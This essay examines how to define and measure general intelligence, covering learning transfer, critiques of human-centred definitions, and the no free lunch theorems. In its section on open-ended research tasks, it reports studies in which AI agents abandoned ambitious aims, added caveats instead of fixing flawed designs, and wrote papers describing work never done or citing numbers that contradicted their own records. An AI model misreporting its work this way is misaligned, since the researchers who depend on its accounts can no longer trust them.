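In the nineteenth century many educators defended Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind in general. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in 1901. In one experiment, people practised judging the areas of rectangles until they had improved a good deal, then judged other sizes and shapes. The improvement carried over only in part, even though the tasks were similar. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share particular elements.

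Later research has been just as discouraging about far transfer. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. The apparent benefits to school results or general cognitive ability in some studies shrank to almost nothing when the comparison group also did something new and engaging instead of carrying on as usual. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined the results of many earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). Memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but far transfer was about zero after they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

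If the criterion requires practice at one task to improve performance at distant ones, people mostly fail it. This would be an odd conclusion, since people are the standard example of general intelligence.

However, these experiments do not show how much people draw on what they already know when they meet something unfamiliar. When researchers teach chess to half of a school class, both halves can already read, count, follow rules and listen to an explanation, so comparing them measures only what a few months of chess adds. An adult can learn a new card game in ten minutes from a spoken explanation, which would be impossible without language, numbers and some experience of games. No experiment can compare this adult with one who has learned nothing, but AI researchers can easily train a network from scratch.

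The sensible version of the criterion therefore requires a machine to learn unfamiliar kinds of task from little experience, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's human does in learning to build hives and dams. It should not require that practising chess improve the machine's poetry, since it doesn't improve people's poetry either.

### From AlphaZero to language models

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is a clear case of a general method that produced narrow systems. It beat the leading programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi after learning only from games against itself. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random settings every time, so nothing learned in chess could reduce the training needed for Go.

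In 2022, DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned many of these by imitating recordings of specialised systems, so its range alone doesn't distinguish it from a collection of narrow systems combined in one network. A more informative experiment used four tasks that DeepMind had kept out of the training. The earlier training helped Gato learn some of these from a limited number of demonstrations, but it didn't help with the Atari game Boxing.

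Researchers have asked whether extra training on mathematics or code improves language models' other abilities. Code seems to help when it is included in a model's original training. In 2024, Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found that including it raised scores on reasoning about ordinary text by up to 8%.

The evidence on mathematics is more mixed. Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), examined more than 20 openly available models with extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that had done well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. The other was reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and training strengthens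 whatever led to correct answers. The versions trained with reinforcement learning generalised well to other areas, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost some of their general abilities. The same subject matter can evidently produce positive or negative transfer depending on how the model learns it.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared six areas. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained in other areas, but they needed specific training for logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. Mathematics, code and science also feature heavily in the text that models originally learn from. This suggests that some of the apparent transfer consists of drawing out skills the model already had, which would be useful but is some way from extreme generalisation.

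### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check each attempt. A program can confirm a sum or run a piece of code almost instantly, so a model can practise on such tasks millions of times. There is no comparable check for whether a research question is worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, which suggests that skill does not carry over freely from the first to the second.

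Their main evidence is a study that all three took part in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so that no model could have found the answers online. They gave each question to an agent (a model that can use tools and carry out many steps by itself) running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

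The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They tested their ideas on small hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the two questions.

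Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had their own solutions in mind. But a larger study in the natural sciences had a similar result. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write 15 papers each, following up unpublished ideas from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

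A third result complicates the explanation. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains. Yet this task has a numerical score, so being able to measure success was not enough. The difficulty may lie as much in coming up with new ideas as in checking them.

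Each of these studies describes a single moment, so none shows that the gap is growing. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. In his view, AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. One test he cites compares models' ratings of arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety with experts' ratings. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

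These figures are good evidence that progress is not confined to mathematics and code, though 16% still leaves most of the legal work undone. They are weaker evidence of transfer. Todd expects progress on such tasks both because AI generalises from tasks that are easier to check and because the standard training methods also work directly on the harder ones, only more slowly. Only the first reason involves transfer. A model that improves at law because it has practised law may be just as useful to a law firm, but its improvement is little evidence of how it would do in a field it was not trained on. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what each model had practised or control the training themselves, as Huan and colleagues did with mathematics.

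## The argument that defining intelligence is circular

When people fail a strict version of the transfer criterion, the natural reaction is to relax the criterion until they pass. That may well be reasonable, but if researchers adjust every definition until humans count as intelligent, it is unclear whether a definition can do more than describe humans.

### Anthropocentrism and anthropomorphism

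Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that may not have them, such as thinking a chatbot is bored with your questions. Anthropocentrism means using humans as the standard for measuring other things, as a newspaper does when it reports a chatbot's score on a college entrance exam as a sign of how intelligent the chatbot is. The newspaper is assuming that an exam written for teenagers measures the same thing in a machine, which doesn't require believing that the chatbot has feelings or thoughts. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that the media repeatedly use entrance exams and IQ tests this way, and so mislead the public.

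Researchers do not always separate anthropomorphism from anthropocentrism. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, define anthropomorphism as attributing human traits to technology. But they also criticise as "anthropomorphic" the assumption that language models should take benchmarks designed for humans, which is anthropocentrism in the sense used here. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, separate the two and suspect that the effort to avoid anthropomorphism encourages anthropocentrism. A researcher anxious not to see a mind in a chatbot may hold it to human standards without a good reason.

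The circularity argument concerns the use of humans as the standard for intelligence. Google DeepMind, for example, avoids assumptions about a machine's inner life in its grid but grades the machine by percentiles of skilled adults.

### How the argument runs

1. Anyone who proposes a definition of intelligence must check it against clear cases.
2. The clear cases are humans, or things that people judge intelligent because they resemble humans.
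3. So anyone whose definition passes the check has fitted it to humans.
4. So we cannot learn from the definition what intelligence is apart from humans.

The circle is in the checking, so a definition can have this problem even if it never mentions people.

A famous remark by the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring is also nearly circular in its wording. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a 1923 magazine article, Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." On its own, the remark gives no way to tell whether a test measures intelligence badly, because whatever the test measures is intelligence by definition.

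In context, Boring was more careful. He had noticed that people who repeat an intelligence test get much the same score, and that a different test ranks them in roughly the same order. He took this as a reason to think the tests measured something, and offered his definition as a narrow starting point "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". It could be extended by correlation. If people who score higher on an intelligence test also tend to do better at some other task, that task partly depends on intelligence too.

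This approach is sensible, but it starts from people. Boring did not accept that a rat learning a maze was taking an intelligence test, because nobody had yet shown by correlation that mazes measured the same thing as the existing tests, which psychologists had written for humans.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), contains some seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some are clearly about people. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, for instance, defined intelligence as the abilities needed for "survival and advancement within a particular culture". Most of the AI researchers' definitions mention only systems, goals and environments.

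Even there, a reference to humans may have been left out. The collection includes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 definition, which describes behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to the demands of its environment. The AI researcher Pei Wang quotes more of the original sentence, which begins by specifying "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action".

Legg and Hutter looked for features that recurred in the collection. They found that intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with its surroundings, that it has to do with success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. They combined these into one sentence, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their sentence does not mention humans, but about half of the definitions behind it came from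 psychologists, most of whom studied people. If the circularity argument is right, it still describes human intelligence.

### Definitions that revise their examples

The argument assumes that clear cases can veto a definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought they could not. In 1950 he described a method called explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for some purpose. He listed four requirements for the new concept:

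- **Similarity.** It should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one, though "considerable differences are permitted".
- **Exactness.** It should have clear rules of use.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should help to state many general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity.** It should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was the everyday word "fish", which once covered whales. Biologists excluded them because a concept without whales was more useful to them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example, "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that requires a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto had long been taught as a planet, but astronomers stopped classifying it as one rather than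 change the definition to keep it.

Similarity is still a requirement. Chen points out that defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but the definition would no longer describe intelligence. The argument's first premise is therefore true only in a weak form. A definition has to agree with most of the clear cases, but it can overrule some of them if it is useful enough to justify doing so. A definition of intelligence can be useful, for example, by helping to predict how a system will do on new tasks, which is how Zhou and colleagues checked their scales of difficulty.

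The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept with a more exact one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear once people use better ones. Strawson's objection has some force here, because someone who asks whether a machine is intelligent and is told that it adapts quickly to new environments may reasonably feel that the question is still open. The objection has less force for engineers and regulators, who need to know what a machine will do and can use a new concept if it helps.

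*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) applied the four requirements to intelligence. Similarity requires the definition to fit an ordinary human, because otherwise it would define something else. But the definition must not rule out non-human intelligence, since people already talk meaningfully about intelligent animals, groups and possible aliens. It should also leave out some things, such as a program that sorts lists. Exactness excludes definitions that rely on equally vague words like "mind" or "thinking". Fruitfulness requires the definition to guide people building a system by distinguishing the features of human intelligence they need to reproduce from those they can ignore.

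The requirements conflict with each other, and Wang concedes that researchers weigh them subjectively. Wang settled on adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen applied the same four requirements to six well-known kinds of definition and preferred a combination of predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the predictions. Explication therefore allows a definition to depart from its examples, but it does not determine a single definition.

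### How thermometers came to correct the hand

Temperature is a good example of a measure that began with human judgement and ended up correcting it, a history the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). At first, people could compare heat only by touch. Later they used thermoscopes, in which a fluid expands as it warms. These had no numerical scale but showed which of two things was hotter, and people had reason to trust them because the results mostly matched what they felt.

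Some early numerical temperature scales used the human body as a fixed point. A table in *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on the book of the same name, lists blood heat for Isaac Newton (1701), the temperature of a healthy body for Daniel Fahrenheit (around 1720), and the hottest water a still hand could bear for John Fowler (around 1727).

But people could also use instruments to correct their sensations. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that the water has the same temperature throughout, and people accept this over what their hands feel. According to Chang, a new standard has to agree with the old one sufficiently, but not completely. Each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and can then correct it, a process he calls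 epistemic iteration.

The choice of instrument was also circular. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and disagree in between. To find out which fluid expands evenly with temperature, one seems to need a thermometer already known to be right. According to Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the nineteenth-century French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they were right.

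Researchers could test a definition of intelligence in a similar way, by writing two tests from it with different tasks and checking whether both produce the same ranking of systems. If the ranking depended on who wrote the test, the definition would have the same problem as mercury thermometers, whose readings vary with the kind of glass.

It is not clear that intelligence can be isolated in the way length and weight can. The journalist Walter Lippmann raised this doubt in a series of articles on the US Army's intelligence tests. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) argued that a test score resembles a measurement of length or weight only because it is a number. People had learned to isolate length and weight in soldiers, bricks and chlorine molecules, he wrote, but nobody had isolated intelligence.

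The physicist Percy Bridgman worried about the same problem even for length. Surveyors measure a field with a rod, and astronomers measure the distance to the Moon by timing light. Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts, which can share a name only because the two methods agree wherever both apply (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). Different intelligence tests agree fairly well when comparing people, but the agreement quickly breaks down when comparing people with machines, as in McCarthy's example of repeating back a string of digits.

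The word "intelligence" may therefore cover several quantities, such as how much a system can do and how quickly it learns. Carnap reached the same conclusion about "probability", which people used both for how strongly evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run. He thought that no broader concept covered both and that much of the dispute over probability came from mixing them up. The temperature comparison shows that a good measure can have a human starting point, but it does not show that intelligence is a single quantity.

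### Animals as clear cases

The argument's second premise, that the clear cases are humans or things resembling them, must be reconciled with a large body of research on animals. Much of it uses a method Boring would have recognised. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, *g*, which accounts for about 40% of the variation between people. Biologists have looked for the same pattern by giving animals batteries of different tasks. In mice, a general factor accounted for 23–44% of the variation, according to *A Modular Mind*, a study of seven primate species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that other researchers have reported a general factor in monkeys and apes, dogs and some birds.

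Researchers find this factor in mice by comparing mice with other mice, so no human score is involved. They can also check it against something unrelated to human resemblance. For example, biologists found a link between cognitive performance and survival in wild striped mice (*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*).

In 2017 the anthropologist Judith Burkart and two colleagues reviewed this research and judged the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence. They also cautioned that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor reflects general intelligence. The factor might come from different mechanisms in different species, with animals relying more on simple association and people more on rules. Some scientists doubt that there is a general ability and think that minds consist mostly of specialised parts.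 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also point out that *g* describes a population, not an individual. If the mice that are good at mazes are also good at recognising smells, the abilities vary together among mice, but this does not show that any mouse is competent at a wide range of tasks, which is what "general" means in AGI.

Other work compares species directly. A team led by the psychologist Esther Herrmann designed a set of tests for young children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, but much better than both kinds of ape on problems about other individuals. Researchers later gave ravens similar tests and reported the result in a paper titled *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Ravens and apes last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so people can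 evidently find intelligence in animals that are not much like them.

A defender of the argument can answer that people chose the tasks and recognised the animals' successes by analogy with their own. This answer has some merit. *Arthropod Intelligence*, a paper about jumping spiders whose brains would fit on a pinhead, makes its case by noting that the spiders' behaviour would normally count as intelligent in a vertebrate. But the answer reduces the premise to the much weaker claim that people have to use their own judgement to recognise intelligence, which is equally true of recognising heat or disease.

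Comparing animals with humans also requires an accurate picture of humans. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for combining two mistakes: defining psychological terms by what humans do, and exaggerating how well humans do it. Suppose a dog finds its way home by following familiar smells, and an observer dismisses this as mere habit because it doesn't involve map-like reasoning. Most commuters also get home by habit, and few could draw an accurate map of the route, so many people would fail the observer's test too. Requiring a machine's practice at chess to improve its poetry, which we don't expect of people, would be the same kind of mistake.

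### A human starting point without human content

Even if the second premise were true and every clear case of intelligence were human, the conclusion would not follow, because what people originally based a concept on need not be part of its current meaning. The foot was originally based on the length of a human foot, but a mountain's height in feet does not depend on the size of anyone's feet.

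Wang offers a way to see how a definition can move away from its starting point. He describes any agent by what it perceives (P), its internal states (S) and its actions (A), and treats every working definition of AI as a claim about the respect in which a computer C should be like a human H. The most demanding kind asks the computer to copy the brain, so that all three match:

P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H

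A definition based only on behaviour would drop the middle condition. More abstract definitions require even less likeness between computer and human, perhaps only that both follow some general principle. All of these definitions start from humans, but the abstract ones keep little that is peculiar to humans. How much to keep is a matter of judgement. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang by philosophers, holds that giving success at tasks a slightly larger role would better fit how people speak of intelligence in animals and human experts.

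A definition of intelligence can be inspired by humans without referring to them. Suppose everyone became twice as good at mental arithmetic overnight. A machine that had only just matched the median skilled adult at arithmetic would no longer count as "Competent" in Google DeepMind's grid, although the machine had not changed, because the grid defines that level by comparison with humans. The number of training examples that the machine saves on a new task would stay the same, so a definition based on this number does not refer to humans, even if people thought of it by watching other people learn.

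The choice of tasks is harder to classify. If people were different, they would probably care about different tasks and test for those instead. A definition can therefore make no reference to humans while a test built from it still reflects human interests. This is the best version of the circularity argument, but it applies to particular tests, which researchers can examine and change, and does not prove that every definition must fail.

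### Two biases in judging language models

Millière and Rathkopf face the same issue with language models. They accept that researchers must begin by comparing models with humans, since humans are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from human writing. But they want researchers to use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. They describe two ways evaluators get this wrong.

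"Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is supposed to measure, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, to find out whether a model has learned English grammar, an evaluator can ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability to. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found in 2024 that checking the probabilities often gave better results. The question also tests the ability to make explicit judgements about grammar, which a model can lack even if it has learned the grammar.

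Test conditions can also favour one side. In an earlier study, people had done better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. The researcher Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

It is not always so easy to decide which of a test's demands are auxiliary. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues showed that language models could match people at letter puzzles, such as working out how to change MNO if ABC becomes ABE. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models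 of the time did badly without tools. The two groups disagree partly about whether keeping one's place in a new sequence is part of analogical reasoning or only happens to accompany it. This question seldom arises with people, because they can usually do both.

A determined defender of a model could also excuse too much by blaming any failure on an auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf propose looking for evidence that such a factor was responsible, if possible by examining the model's internal workings.

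The other bias they describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", which means treating any difference from the human way of solving a problem as proof that the machine cannot really solve it. In their example, a model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. A model that had learned a general method would be competent, even if no person adds that way. Competence depends on whether the method works on new cases, and Block's conversation machine also lacked such a method. This standard for addition does not depend on how humans add, even though humans provided the example.

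### Removing humans, keeping them or dropping the word

Someone who still wants a definition can try to remove humans from it entirely. Legg and Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which turns their one-sentence definition into a formula. Such a definition can apply equally to a person, a raven and a program. But something other than human interests then has to determine which environments count and how much, and the result may disagree with ordinary judgements so often that it fails Carnap's requirement of similarity.

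Another option is to accept humans as the standard explicitly, as Chollet does when he limits generality to tasks within human experience. This gives up on defining intelligence as such, but it makes the definition easier to test and keeps it close to what most people want to know. It also raises the question of which humans to use. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison rather than a definition, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because human abilities are themselves suited to a narrow range of tasks. An evaluator can address the differences among people by naming a comparison group and reporting its performance. The objection that human abilities are narrow is harder to answer, since it implies that a machine could match people exactly without being very general.

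The remaining option is to drop the word "intelligence". Boring thought psychologists would have done better to choose "some other and more technical term" for what their tests measured, but he believed it was too late to change. Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. This avoids arguments about what intelligence is, and a buyer or regulator may lose nothing by it. It still requires human judgement, however, because someone has to choose the weights in their formula.

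## Why general cannot mean every possible task

Dhar and colleagues' formula for generality requires someone to choose how much weight each task gets. A family of mathematical results, the "no free lunch" theorems, shows that every learner gets the same score if the formula includes every possible task and weights them all equally. Equal weighting might seem the fairest choice because it would not favour the tasks that people happen to care about, but it cannot distinguish one learner from another.

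### The no free lunch theorems

Suppose there are three mushrooms, A, B and C, each labeled 1 if it is edible and 0 if not. There are eight ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner, the copier, guesses that C has the same label as B, and another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite.

| True labels of A, B, C | Copier's guess for C | Contrarian's guess for C | Who is right |
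|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | copier |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | contrarian |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | contrarian |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | copier |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | copier |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | contrarian |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | contrarian |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | copier |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule would do better. For example, once a learner has seen that A is 0 and B is 1, only two labellings remain, and they differ in the label of C. Any guess is right in one of the two, so tossing a coin works equally well.

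David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples when all possible two-label problems are weighted equally, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recount in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. More examples don't help, because under equal weighting the labels a learner has seen are irrelevant to the ones it hasn't. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of people who have classified the sky as blue for 1,000 years. If all sequences of sky colours are equally likely, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue.

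Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where a program looks for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. A problem f assigns a value to every option. Let d be the list of values that a search method a has found after m tries. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f. A method that always moves uphill is therefore no better at finding a summit, on average, than one that moves downhill or wanders at random. If it beats random search on some problems, it must do worse than random search on the rest.

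The theorem assumes that there are finitely many options and values and that trying the same option twice counts only once. It does not account for each method's running time. The most important assumption here is that all problems are weighted equally, although Wolpert and Macready showed that the result also holds for some unequal weightings.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

If no learner can be good at everything, then people can't be either. Some researchers conclude that human intelligence is specialised for the problems our ancestors faced, and that the term "general intelligence" doesn't refer to anything.

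Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, took this position on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that the term "general intelligence" is meant to describe human-level intelligence, and that our impression of being general is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the speed and memory to explore many lines of play.

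Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he said the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. Hassabis also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

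The Turing machine argument seems weak. In the mushroom example, a learner that sees all three labels can get every labelling right by writing them down. With unlimited memory and data, memorization is enough for any task of this kind. But learning is useful because it helps with cases the learner hasn't seen, and the no free lunch theorems are about those cases.

LeCun's chess example shows that people perform poorly at one task compared with machines, which is little evidence of how many tasks they can do. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is much better, because it concerns what people have done with their limited brains.

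Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". Both sides accept that no finite system can be good at everything, but LeCun objects to calling anything less "general". In ordinary use, though, the word doesn't require completeness. People call a shop a general store even though it doesn't sell everything.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague proposed superhuman adaptable intelligence as a different goal for the field. They define it as the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

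Their case against AGI rests on three requirements for a good definition:

- **It must be feasible.** A definition that covers everything computable fails because of the no free lunch theorems. Goldfeder and colleagues add that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets next to nothing.
- **It must be consistent.** A definition that calls human abilities general fails because they are not. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and that people can't match the animals that navigate by echo.
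- **It must be possible to assess.** OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, fails because evaluators would need an ever-growing set of tests.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems usually outperform general ones. AlphaFold greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes because its developers designed and trained it for that one task. They think an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either task.

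That may be true, but the theorems don't show it. They concern averages over all possible tasks, so they don't rule out one system being the best at two particular tasks. The energy argument assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, but a system that transfers what it has learned can use the same effort many times. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can produce either positive or negative transfer. Researchers have to find out case by case which effect is larger.

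Measuring speed of learning, like counting the training examples that a learner saves, still requires choosing tasks. If every possible labelling of the mushrooms counts equally, no learner gets better at guessing unseen labels, so none learns faster than another. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the tasks to those that humans can do and those that are useful. They admit that they don't define usefulness, though they mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions. They leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument. That separation is doubtful, because two evaluators with different ideas of what is useful could time the same two systems and disagree about which is more adaptable.

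The definition also depends on humans, since a system has to exceed them at everything they can do. This is somewhat inconsistent, because the proposal criticises others for using human performance as a benchmark.

### Generality relative to a task distribution

Majumdar keeps the term AGI but argues that "this system is AGI" is incomplete, much as "Lisbon is far away" is incomplete until someone says from where. The full statement is

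AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is a set of tasks, μ gives their weights, Π is the scoring rule, and B sets limits on resources such as computing power and time. The system has to satisfy nine conditions, including transfer, robustness and an accurate sense of its own chances of success. The condition for breadth is that the tasks on which it reaches a chosen score must carry at least 1 − δ of the total weight. If δ is 0.05, for example, the system may fail on tasks that make up 5% of the weight.

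Majumdar's basic result is that a system can count as AGI under one weighting of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the weight on a task the system does well, then moves it all to one the system does badly. But nobody would test generality with a single task, so the proof doesn't show how much the verdict would vary among sensible weightings.

Majumdar also proves that, for any finite set of tasks, evaluators who can choose the weights can lower a system's average score to its score on its worst task, but no further. A system that scores 0.9 on 99 tasks and 0 on the hundredth is therefore guaranteed only an average of 0. To count as general under every choice of weights, a system would have to succeed at every task.

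The more striking claim is that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can overturn the verdict. The proof has two steps, shown here with δ at 0.05:

1. Find one task that the system fails. The theorem assumes that there is one, but the task may have had no weight at all in the original test.
2. Shrink all the original weights by 6% and give the failed task the 6% this frees up. The system now succeeds on at most 94% of the weight, and the condition requires 95%.

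The proof works only if the change is larger than δ, so "arbitrarily small" is an overstatement. Giving 6% of a broad test to one obscure task is not a small change. Less weight has to move if the system was already close to failing. If it had already failed on 4% of the weight, moving slightly more than 1% would be enough. This is true of any test with a pass mark, and an evaluator can deal with it by reporting the score as well as the verdict.

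Some of the other results need more qualification. Majumdar's theorem on transfer bounds the average gap between a system's score on n practice tasks and its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution. The gap is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much the trained system depends on which practice tasks it got. This limits how misleading the practice scores can be, but not how far learning can carry over. The proof of a theorem against universal robustness works only if the definition of robustness allows no failures.

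Majumdar also argues that no program can inspect the code of any given system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI, so a system could not reliably certify itself or its successors. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out deciding such questions for programs in general, including those that never stop. But Majumdar's systems have limited resources. If the set of tasks is finite and each task has a time limit, an evaluator could in principle run the system on all of them and add up the scores. The result can therefore hold only under looser limits, and even then it would not prevent anyone from showing that a particular system qualifies.

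Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning unless they specify the tasks. This seems right, but forecasters can easily fix the problem by naming a test and a pass mark.

### The world's tasks share structure

The main reply to the no free lunch theorems is that our world is nothing like one in which every possible task has equal weight. Suppose the mushrooms are ordered by size, and edibility changes at most once as size increases. This rules out the labellings 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. The copier is right in four of the remaining six, and the contrarian in only two.

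Goldblum and colleagues make this argument using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. A short program can produce a repetitive pattern, but a random list needs a program about as long as the list itself. Nearly all possible data are random in this sense. Fewer than one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by even 21 bits, so weighting all possible tasks equally gives almost all the weight to tasks where there is nothing to learn. By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, the labels of most datasets shrank well below the size that random labels would need.

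Other experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. They turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into a small image with one pixel per column, and gave the images to networks built for recognising photographs. These networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, and they still predicted well even though the position of the pixels here had no meaning. GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas than to complicated ones. Even untrained language models, with parameters set at random, tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one learner can handle a wide range of real problems, and that the theorems should play no part in deciding how specialised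 a model needs to be.

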